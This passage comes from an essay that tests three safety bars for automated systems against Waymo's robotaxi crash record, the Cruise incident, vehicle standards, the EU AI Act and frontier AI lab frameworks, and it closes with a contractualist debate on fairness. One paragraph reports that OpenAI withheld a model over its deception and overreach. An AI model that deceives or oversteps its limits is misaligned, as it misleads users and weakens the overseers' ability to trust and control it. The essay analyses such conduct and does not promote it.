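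Road experience alone can't show that a new car meets such a target. In one of the engineers' examples, a company sells 5,000 automated cars a year, and each covers 5,000 kilometres a year on motorways with the system on. After five years the fleet would have driven about 310 million kilometres in that mode, less than the average distance between two fatal crashes. The engineers therefore rely mainly on simulation before launch and compare its predictions with road data afterwards.

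In a later demonstration, a simulated motorway system had an estimated 31.8% fewer crashes overall. The collision risk fell by 57.3% when another car cut in and by 11.5% when the system passed a motorway entrance. But the system was no better or slightly worse than the simulated human driver when approaching the end of a traffic jam or meeting a pedestrian on the motorway. The risk also rose when the system reached its limits and braked to a stop because the driver had not taken over.

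One of the framework's objectives is for an automated system to avoid more risk than it causes, so these losses need not prevent approval. The trade-off step at least requires the company to disclose them, and the engineers suggest that an internal committee with varied expertise weigh them. The engineers exclude the monetary cost of crashes from the calculation, so savings can't offset injuries, but fewer injuries in one situation can still offset more in another.

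### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen of the University of Miami School of Law consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They doubt the public would accept this, because the technology would have moved risk onto a vulnerable group.

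This objection supports something close to a group-by-group bar. Koopman and Widen's examples of groups that may need protection include road workers, people with impaired senses, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. A company could never collect enough crash data to test safety separately for every such group. In their summary, Koopman and Widen ask companies to minimise risk transfers in general and to allow no net transfer onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. They acknowledge that avoiding such transfers may reduce the technology's total safety benefit.

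Koopman and Widen also object to letting a fleet's good record excuse negligent driving. Courts decide whether a driver was negligent from the facts of each case, and having saved a thousand lives does not entitle a person to run a red light and kill someone. They would hold the computer to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible.

This rule applies to single events but differs from the case-by-case bar. Suppose the shuttle rolls through a stop sign and hits a pedestrian. If the usual bus driver also ignores that sign and would have hit the same pedestrian, the shuttle has driven negligently but left the pedestrian no worse off. Now suppose the shuttle obeys every rule and brakes promptly, but still hits someone whom an unusually quick driver would have missed. That person is worse off than with the quick driver, but nobody has been negligent.

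Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to have a better record than humans both in crashes where they are at fault and in all crashes, because a vehicle can cause crashes without being legally at fault. If other drivers ran into the back of robotaxis twice as often as into ordinary cars, the robotaxis' odd braking could be the cause even if they were never legally at fault.

Their remaining objection concerns avoidable patterns of harm. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolls through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are much safer, so the cars would pass both an aggregate bar and a bar based on types of road user. They would fail ALARP, because the manufacturer could presumably make them stop at the signs.

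American regulators already work roughly this way. NHTSA can order a recall when a feature poses an unreasonable risk, and it usually acts on specific defects, whatever the vehicle's overall crash rate. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a recall of a driving feature that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Such a recall reduces safety little if the manufacturer can fix the software quickly. But taking a whole fleet off the road for months could lead to more deaths than the defect would, if the fleet is safer than the drivers who would replace it.

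Koopman and Widen add that an average can hide where an improvement comes from. Suppose the existing fleet has 100 crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking would have 80 crashes with humans driving and 90 with the automated driver on. The automated cars would have 10% fewer crashes than the existing fleet, but 12.5% more than the same new cars driven by humans. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite an analysis in which Noah Goodall estimated that early users of one automated feature had an 11% higher crash rate when it was on.

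### What the industry standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, assesses each hazard separately. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine how rigorous the safety measures must be. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard does not explicitly require companies to calculate the risk of the whole vehicle, so a design like the shuttle with eight acceptable hazards and an unacceptable total could pass. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, add that the standard never states what level of risk its measures are meant to achieve. That was less of a problem when a human driver could take over from the system.

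A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that evaluating the remaining risk under this standard involves quantifying the system's "macroscopic risk".

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, puts more emphasis on total risk. It defines a vehicle as safe if its overall risk after safety measures is acceptable, and strongly recommends adding up the separate risks. It also lists many hazards and situations to consider. Its third edition added examples about emergency responders, vulnerable road users and crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. These lists make it harder for a company to overlook a group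 or a recurring problem, but the standard doesn't limit the risk to any one group or from any one problem. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable risk levels. The company writing the safety case therefore decides what counts as safe.

The newer ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems and on monitoring them after deployment (officially summarized in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025)). Its section on defining risk acceptance criteria includes a "quantitative risk balance" as an example solution. While the standard was being drafted, Cieslik and colleagues described it as covering both a positive risk balance and the avoidance of unreasonable risk, which would combine a test of total risk with closer scrutiny of particular dangers. Mudunuri (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following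 UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, recommends using the two standards together.

Koopman and Widen want to change the definitions so that a system counts as acceptable only if it meets every one of a set of safety constraints. These could include a positive risk balance, limits on individual risks and limits on patterns of harm. A company could still try to minimise total harm, but only among designs that met all the constraints. Koopman and Widen also deliberately leave out the usual restriction of a safety case to a defined environment, because a vehicle without a human driver must itself detect when it has left that environment and respond safely.

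Waymo's safety researchers argue in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) that a developer needs both aggregate statistics and assessments of single events. They describe twelve criteria that Waymo uses before it releases new software. One compares predicted crash rates at each level of severity with a human benchmark. Others cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, situations that could cause serious injury, and interactions with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Engineers must also track each risk that remains above "very low" until they resolve it.

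Waymo's use of twelve criteria shows that developers don't look only at the average, but it doesn't show that any criterion is a firm limit. In the collision avoidance test, Waymo compares its software with a model driver in groups of scenarios. Each scenario counts for the software if it does better than the model driver and against it if it does worse, so gains can offset losses within a group. The company also combines the twelve results by judgement, and no criterion formally takes priority. Favarò and colleagues note that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked deployments.

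They argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one fully quantitative total, which is a good reason to use judgement. But their paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell how large a shortfall Waymo would accept in one area because of good results in another. Waymo (2025) says the industry has reached no consensus on how companies should build the case for deployment.

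Waymo can also limit the harm from a mistaken judgement by introducing software gradually, capping the miles a fleet may drive or excluding difficult conditions such as dense fog. If a release has an unexpected defect that injures one person per million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles limits the expected harm to 0.2 injuries before the company reviews the results. But a cap doesn't change the risk per mile, so it can't make a system fair to a group that bears too much of the risk.

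### The two-level rule in law and medicine

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to ensure that both "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are acceptable. Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

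Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 20 qualified applicants in every 1,000, while human recruiters reject 50. Most of the 20 are parents with career gaps. The provider could not defend the tool by its lower total alone, because it must also judge whether the hazard to these parents is acceptable. The Act does not set a numerical limit for the single hazard or the total, or make human performance the comparator. A provider might therefore have to fix a tool that already does better than people, or might be able to justify one that does slightly worse.

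Judging each hazard also differs from judging the risk to each group. The provider might record "misreads unusual CVs" as one small hazard without noticing that nearly all the errors affect applicants who trained abroad. The duty to consider vulnerable groups helps only if somebody checks whom the errors affect.

ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, has a similar structure but covers benefits in more detail. After adding safety measures, the manufacturer evaluates each remaining risk. If one is still too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may consider whether the device's benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer then weighs the overall remaining risk against the benefits.

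If software that reads scans often misses tumours in images from one type of scanner, its maker can point to the tumours the software finds elsewhere only after checking whether it can retrain the software or exclude that scanner. MEDTEQ's *The risk benefit misdirection*, a commentary on the standard, warns that manufacturers may skip this step because the standard doesn't require them to record why they could not reduce the risk further.

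### What carries over to general-purpose models

The shuttle's safety case depends on a known route and a comparison with a human. A general-purpose model has neither, because people may use it to write software, discuss an illness or plan a crime. Its developer can't list every use, estimate how often each will occur, or compare the results with a single human job. Claims about particular dangers are easier to apply to such a model than a claim about total harm.

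Google DeepMind already uses safety cases in this way. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a level of capability that could cause severe harm without safeguards, for example in cyberattacks. Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it.

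Limits on individual AI risks work like the space shuttle's limits on single hazards, since a low risk of cyberattacks can't make up for a high risk of biological attacks. But these limits usually apply to what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, because developers can measure those things before launch and can't measure future harm. Several risks that are each just below their limits may also add up to a large total risk.

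OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a minimum standard applied outside those three areas. OpenAI did not treat the model's improvements over its predecessor, whatever they were, as enough to make up for its deception and overreach. A minimum standard differs from a ban on getting worse, because a model could be slightly more deceptive than its predecessor and still meet the standard, or less deceptive and still fall short. Press reports mentioned both the company's standards and the comparison with the earlier model, so it isn't clear how much each influenced the decision.

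For misuse, developers often consider marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other tools. If anyone can download a model that gives dangerous instructions, withholding an equally capable one may prevent little harm. But each release can raise the risk that the next model is compared with. Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1%, and each new model adds 0.1 percentage points, which its developer considers negligible. After ten releases the chance will have doubled, although every developer could say its own model made little difference. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would prevent this, as it would prevent biocreep in medical trials.

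OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a restricted version of this reasoning. The company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similar dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If every company adopted only this last condition, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. The condition on overall risk is therefore more important, but it is also harder to check.

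Other frameworks allow benefits to count. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 committed the company to considering both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release models. This includes gains that a list of dangers leaves out, such as faster medical research. But it could also let a company offset a risk to bystanders with convenience for its customers, unless the company must first reduce the risk, as ISO 14971 requires.

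The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the same two-level rule. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must determine that each systemic risk they identify is acceptable, and that the overall systemic risk is too. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

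It also lets developers skip some of the usual work on a systemic risk, such as bringing in independent evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a lower biological risk can't compensate for a higher cyber risk. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, and must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capability, apart from a negligible margin of error.

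The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it works. These conditions make it harder for small increases in risk to accumulate through a chain of comparisons. They also mean that the shortcut mainly suits smaller models and minor updates. A model much more capable than its predecessors will usually score higher on at least some of the tests, so its developer will have to show without the comparison that the added risk is acceptable.

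## What does the robotaxi record show under each bar?

Waymo's robotaxis have the largest public record for testing the three bars. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (55 fewer), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (841 fewer). These figures imply about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024.

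With the average driver as comparator, Waymo clears the aggregate bar by a wide margin, provided the benchmark is sound.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its robotaxis use, and leaves out freeways. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven, regardless of fault, so a robotaxi that somebody rear-ends at a red light counts against Waymo.

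Waymo adjusts the result for location because crashes are more common on busy city streets. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is five crashes per million miles, even if most people drive in the suburbs.

Waymo also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, by dividing the recorded injury rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 697 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries and airbags this way.

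Waymo says it can't calculate a separate benchmark for attentive, unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover. Drivers with half the average injury rate would still have had about 512 injury crashes, nearly three times as many as Waymo. Careful and competent drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo. Nobody has measured how far below average their rate is, so we can't tell from the record whether Waymo meets the British standard.

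Other comparisons are also disputed. One report rated New York's existing taxis and ride-hailing cars safer than Waymo's fleet, but Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that conclusion. Waymo says it cannot make the comparison itself because no public data on taxis or ride-hailing cover a wide enough range of crashes.

### Outside checks and criticism

In January 2026, several researchers told Zipper that they were not convinced by the record (*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, 2026). Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and objected that Waymo controls what it shares. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes. An interviewee in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside analysis would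 be more credible, but said "no one else has picked up the baton".

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, did so in July. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

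Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on very few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. Waymo (2025) had already stopped displaying its comparison of all police-reported crashes, citing problems with California's data.

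The human benchmark for San Francisco depends heavily on who calculates it. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from Waymo giving more weight to dense central streets. The two analyses also count injuries differently, so they give different rates for Waymo's cars. Waymo's rate is 76% below the human benchmark in one analysis and 90% below it in the other, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

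The IIHS study still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on the companies' own descriptions, which can mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read similar reports from all the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven of these from the text.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison because they have no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags inflate even in an empty car. Crashes in which any vehicle's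 airbag inflated also fell by 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the improvement.

Insurance claims are a check that depends more on who was responsible. In a study of 3.8 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the robotaxis led to 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a larger study of 25.3 million miles, in which property claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent cars with modern driver assistance. This largely answers the concern that robotaxis look safe because they are newer, though Waymo took part in both studies.

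Software updates are harder to deal with. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a good record is weak evidence about software that didn't produce it. Waymo replies that splitting the data leaves too few crashes to analyse. Both points are sound. A version that crashed at the human rate and drove 10 million miles before Waymo replaced it would have about two serious crashes on average, and about a 12% chance of having none.

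Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety figures mean little without information about the remote workers who assist the cars. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance met industry standards. Remote workers are part of the system, so their help doesn't invalidate the system's safety figures. But if a company later gave each worker more cars to assist, it could not assume the same results.

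Critics also look for an effect on citywide injuries. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. It calls this a 2.6% increase, but its counts give 0.4%. Waymo drove 13.5 million miles there in 2024. At the crash rates Waymo reports for the city, that mileage would mean about 80 fewer injury crashes a year. This is under 3% of the citywide injury count, and ordinary variation could easily hide it.

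More driving could also reduce the benefit. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. But its own injury rates imply that rides replacing human-driven ones would have to cover 5.6 times as many miles before injury crashes increased. Waymo rides could add crashes from the first mile if they replaced walking or bus trips.

### What the data show about deaths

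Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving such evidence requires in *Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes. If a fleet has *r* deaths per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*). To rule out a rate above 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

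*N* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. The first fatal crash involving a driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either of its first two fatal crashes. Both deaths count in the calculation regardless of fault, so the required distance is about 578 million miles.

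Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by the two fatal crashes to get one per 64 million miles. This rate isn't directly comparable to the lower American average of about one death per 80 million miles. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash.

A closer comparison uses IIHS data on human drivers in Waymo's areas, who were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 2.8 fatal crashes over the 127 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo was involved in two, which is slightly better than average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

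At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's three serious crashes include any deaths it has confirmed from police reports, so at most three crashes were confirmed fatal. If all three were, the 95% interval would run from 90% below the human rate to 47% above it. The data therefore show no sign that robotaxis kill more often than human drivers, but they can't yet establish that robotaxis kill less often.

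In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average driver, and called its claims to be saving lives "hype". Waymo's growth has shortened that wait. At the rate of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in March, it would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. Koopman has also suggested that 2 billion miles would be enough for a clear comparison, and at that rate Waymo would reach that total in about another eight years. The steep fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but a system could avoid most serious crashes and still fail in a rare situation that is usually fatal.

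### Results for each kind of road user and crash

Waymo's record looks nearly as good under the group-by-group bar as it does in total. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (87 fewer), 86% fewer that injured cyclists (56 fewer) and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists (36 fewer). The table shows Waymo's rounded counts by crash type, with the number expected from human drivers first.

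| Type of crash | Any injury: expected, observed | Airbag inflated: expected, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93, 7 | Not listed |
| Cyclist | 65, 9 | Not listed |
| Motorcycle | 43, 8 | Not listed |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404, 15 | 241, 12 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68, 12 | 23, 3 |
| Front-to-rear | 169, 88 | 57, 34 |
| Head-on | Not listed | 13, 9 (not significant) |
| Single vehicle | 72, 2 | 54, 0 |
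| Secondary crash | 55, 23 | 30, 19 (not significant) |

No row shows an increase, though the head-on figures are the least certain. With nine crashes observed and 13 expected, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% lower to 31% higher than the human rate.

The older IIHS sample was less reassuring for cyclists, with a crash rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. That figure came from three crashes, and its interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the risk could have been much lower or much higher than with human drivers. Waymo's later figures, nine injury crashes where 65 were expected, are much stronger evidence, though they come from the company and exclude crashes without injuries.

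Front-to-rear crashes improved least, with a 48% drop in those causing injuries and a 41% drop in those deploying airbags. Robotaxis have less control over whether another driver hits them from behind than over whether they hit the car ahead. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, though the interval for that estimate just included no difference. Koopman and Widen feared that robotaxis' braking would endanger the drivers behind them, but any such effect has not been large enough to raise the rate of these crashes above the human rate.

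These categories don't separate children from adults, or wheelchair users from other pedestrians. Federal crash reports also record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt. The fall in pedestrian injury crashes rules out a rise in the number involving a large group, but not a small one. If children accounted for 15 of the 93 expected crashes, their number must have fallen, because only seven crashes happened. But if wheelchair users accounted for one of the 93, three of the seven could have involved them. Their risk would then appear to have tripled while the table still showed a 93% improvement for pedestrians, though with so few cases nobody could tell a real increase from bad luck.

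### Crashes that a human driver might have avoided

By the limits explained earlier, human drivers would have avoided between 0 and 183 of Waymo's injury crashes. Breaking the crashes down by type doesn't raise the lower limit, because no type became more common.

Individual crash reports help more. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 24, somebody hit the Waymo from a different direction, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped. Fault was mixed or unclear in four, including the Santa Monica crash discussed earlier.

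The remaining two crashes didn't involve contact with a Waymo. In one, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped for over two minutes in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. An SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

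A human driver would almost certainly have kept going, so these two people were very probably newly harmed. One such case is enough for Waymo to fail the case-by-case bar. But Waymo's comparison excludes the crash because it happened on a freeway and involved no contact with the robotaxi. Police records don't list vehicles that avoid contact, so Waymo leaves out its own no-contact crashes to match the human data.

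In another case, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot at 4 mph. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. A human driver might also have run over the foot, but would surely have moved the car sooner.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses, and in December 2025 the company issued a voluntary recall to fix this. Cummings suggested that a faulty software update might be the cause. Waymo didn't address that directly, but told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing and review.

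The recall addressed a specific defect, so Waymo's average crash rate does not appear to have influenced it. The average would not have revealed the problem, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone is not counted as a crash. Even a tenfold rise in the danger to children leaving buses could go unnoticed in a total of seven pedestrian injury crashes.

In a discussion of the school bus cases, Koopman predicted that society will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, whatever the statistics show. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than a single viral video. Such data is a good basis for estimating total harm. But when several cars make the same mistake at school buses, they probably share a fault that engineers can fix, and waiting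 for enough injuries to change the average would be a poor way to find it.

**Freeway construction zones.** On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol operation to slow traffic on Interstate 280.

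The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. It told KQED that the "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment posed an imminent hazard (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

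Nobody was worse off after the Burlingame incident, so it would not by itself violate the case-by-case bar. The DMV acted because of risk, mainly to one group, road workers, so its reasoning is closest to the group-by-group bar, although it cited no comparison with human drivers.

The DMV didn't mention Waymo's average in its stated reasons for the ban. The average would have been little help because the published benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Its 271.3 million miles on other roads can't show how its cars behave when cones close a lane at 65 mph. The ban didn't affect Waymo's service on city streets, where the evidence is much better.

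On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. After stopping, it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The human driver caused the first impact, and a person driving the second car might not have avoided her either. But that person would probably have stayed stopped, so the dragging was very likely a new harm. A count of serious-injury crashes could miss it, because if the earlier impacts had already injured her seriously, the crash would count once whether or not the car then dragged her.

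According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise lost its permits to test cars without a driver and to carry passengers in them. California regulators also fined the company after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash, so its dishonesty as well as its driving shaped the response. Cruise paid the woman about $10 million in a settlement, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

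Nothing in these accounts suggests that Cruise's average influenced the regulators. Outsiders could not have checked that average as they now check Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked mileage data.

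## Is it fair to make some people worse off for a better average?

The two people whose truck broke through a railing near the Golden Gate Bridge were not Waymo passengers. They would very probably have been unhurt if a person had been driving in place of the Waymo that blocked the lane. By Waymo's figures its cars have prevented hundreds of injury crashes, but other people received that benefit. The distributional objection to the aggregate bar is that it allows this kind of exchange. It has three premises:

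1. The system seriously harms some people who would have escaped harm under the comparator.
2. The gains go to others, and the people harmed often neither use the system nor consent to it.
3. A gain for one person does not make up for a serious harm to another.

If all three are true, deploying the system is unfair to those people even when total harm falls.

In the 1,000-case example, group B has the clearest complaint, because the system raises its members' risk of failure from 5% to 9%. Any of the eight newly harmed people who belong to group A were unlucky, since the system cut their risk by about three-quarters.

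### Counting everyone's harm equally

On the aggregative view, the third premise is false. If everyone's harm matters equally, keeping people in charge prevents harm to eight people but allows equally serious harm to 38 others. Rejecting the system would make sense only if harm to each of the eight counted at least 4.75 times as much as harm to each of the 38.

American regulators have long reasoned in a similar way. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, cites executive orders in which Presidents Reagan, Clinton and Obama told federal agencies to maximise the net benefits of regulation to society.

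Critics of this approach usually point to cases where the harms differ greatly in size. Rüger imagines a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. If harms add up, we should let Ann die if that would prevent enough headaches. Many people think no number would be enough, because nobody with a headache loses anything close to what Ann would lose.

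This is a good reason not to let convenience offset injuries. It is a much weaker reason when the harms are alike, as in the example, where each of the 38 stands to lose exactly as much as each of the eight.

### A policy that lowers everyone's risk

The ex ante answer doesn't depend on adding up harms across people. It has four steps:

1. Before the cases are handled, nobody knows whom the system will harm.
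2. The system lowers each person's risk.
3. Anyone deciding only for themselves would therefore choose it.
4. A policy that everyone has good reason to choose for themselves is fair to each of them, including those it later harms.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a version of this answer. Contractualism is the view that an action is right only if one can justify it to everyone it affects. As Rüger explains, Frick breaks the choice of a vaccine for a million children into a million separate choices. A doctor treating only Ann would choose a 99.9% chance of full health for her over the certainty of a paralysed leg. The same goes for every other child, so whatever happens, the doctor can say the choice was in each child's best interest when it was made.

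Frick contrasts this with a vaccine that is certain to fail 1,000 children who can be identified in advance by their genes. Nobody could tell those children that the vaccine was a good bet for them. Frick would reject this vaccine even if the only alternative left every child with a paralysed leg.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving made a similar argument when it compared programming that minimises casualties with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. It made this argument on the condition that the risk fall for "every single road user in equal measure".

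The example system doesn't meet this condition if people know their group, because the second step is then false for group B. Frick's view settles such conflicts by comparing the strongest individual complaint on each side, discounted by how unlikely the harm is, regardless of how many people share it. If changes in risk measure the complaints, each member of group B has a complaint of 4 percentage points against the system, and each member of group A has one of 3.8 points against keeping people in charge. The system narrowly loses, even though group A is nine times as large.

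If the system had failed in eight of group B's cases instead of nine, that group's complaint would have been only 3 points. Frick's view would then have favored the system even though it still raised group B's risk, so the view is more permissive than the group-by-group bar.

Ignoring numbers can also lead to a much larger loss of life. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would prevent two deaths on average. None of the 100 has as strong a claim as Jones, so Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, the same cut in risk would prevent 20 deaths on average, but the theory would still favor rescuing Jones. Frick concedes that this goes too far and that the theory must be combined with a separate principle about the total loss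 of life.

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante answer lets too much depend on ignorance. In one example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass, and makes a bystander choose the villain's target. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, the hostage inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the glass diverts the bullets, but the debris permanently disfigures the hostages inside, lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. When everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her.

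Now suppose that the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each has the same expected well-being:

villain shoots at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

villain shoots at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

The ex ante answer now favours the shot that kills someone, although the only change is that nobody can see into the boxes.

An AI company could exploit the same feature. If it never recorded who belonged to group B, each of the 1,000 people would appear to face a fall in risk from 5% to 2%, and the system would pass. Frick accepts decisions made without full information when getting more would cost too much. But unless companies have a duty to look for groups whose risk rises, they will find it easier to pass by not looking. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what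 people know. On that approach, the lack of records should not weaken group B's complaint.

### Someone will still bear the harm

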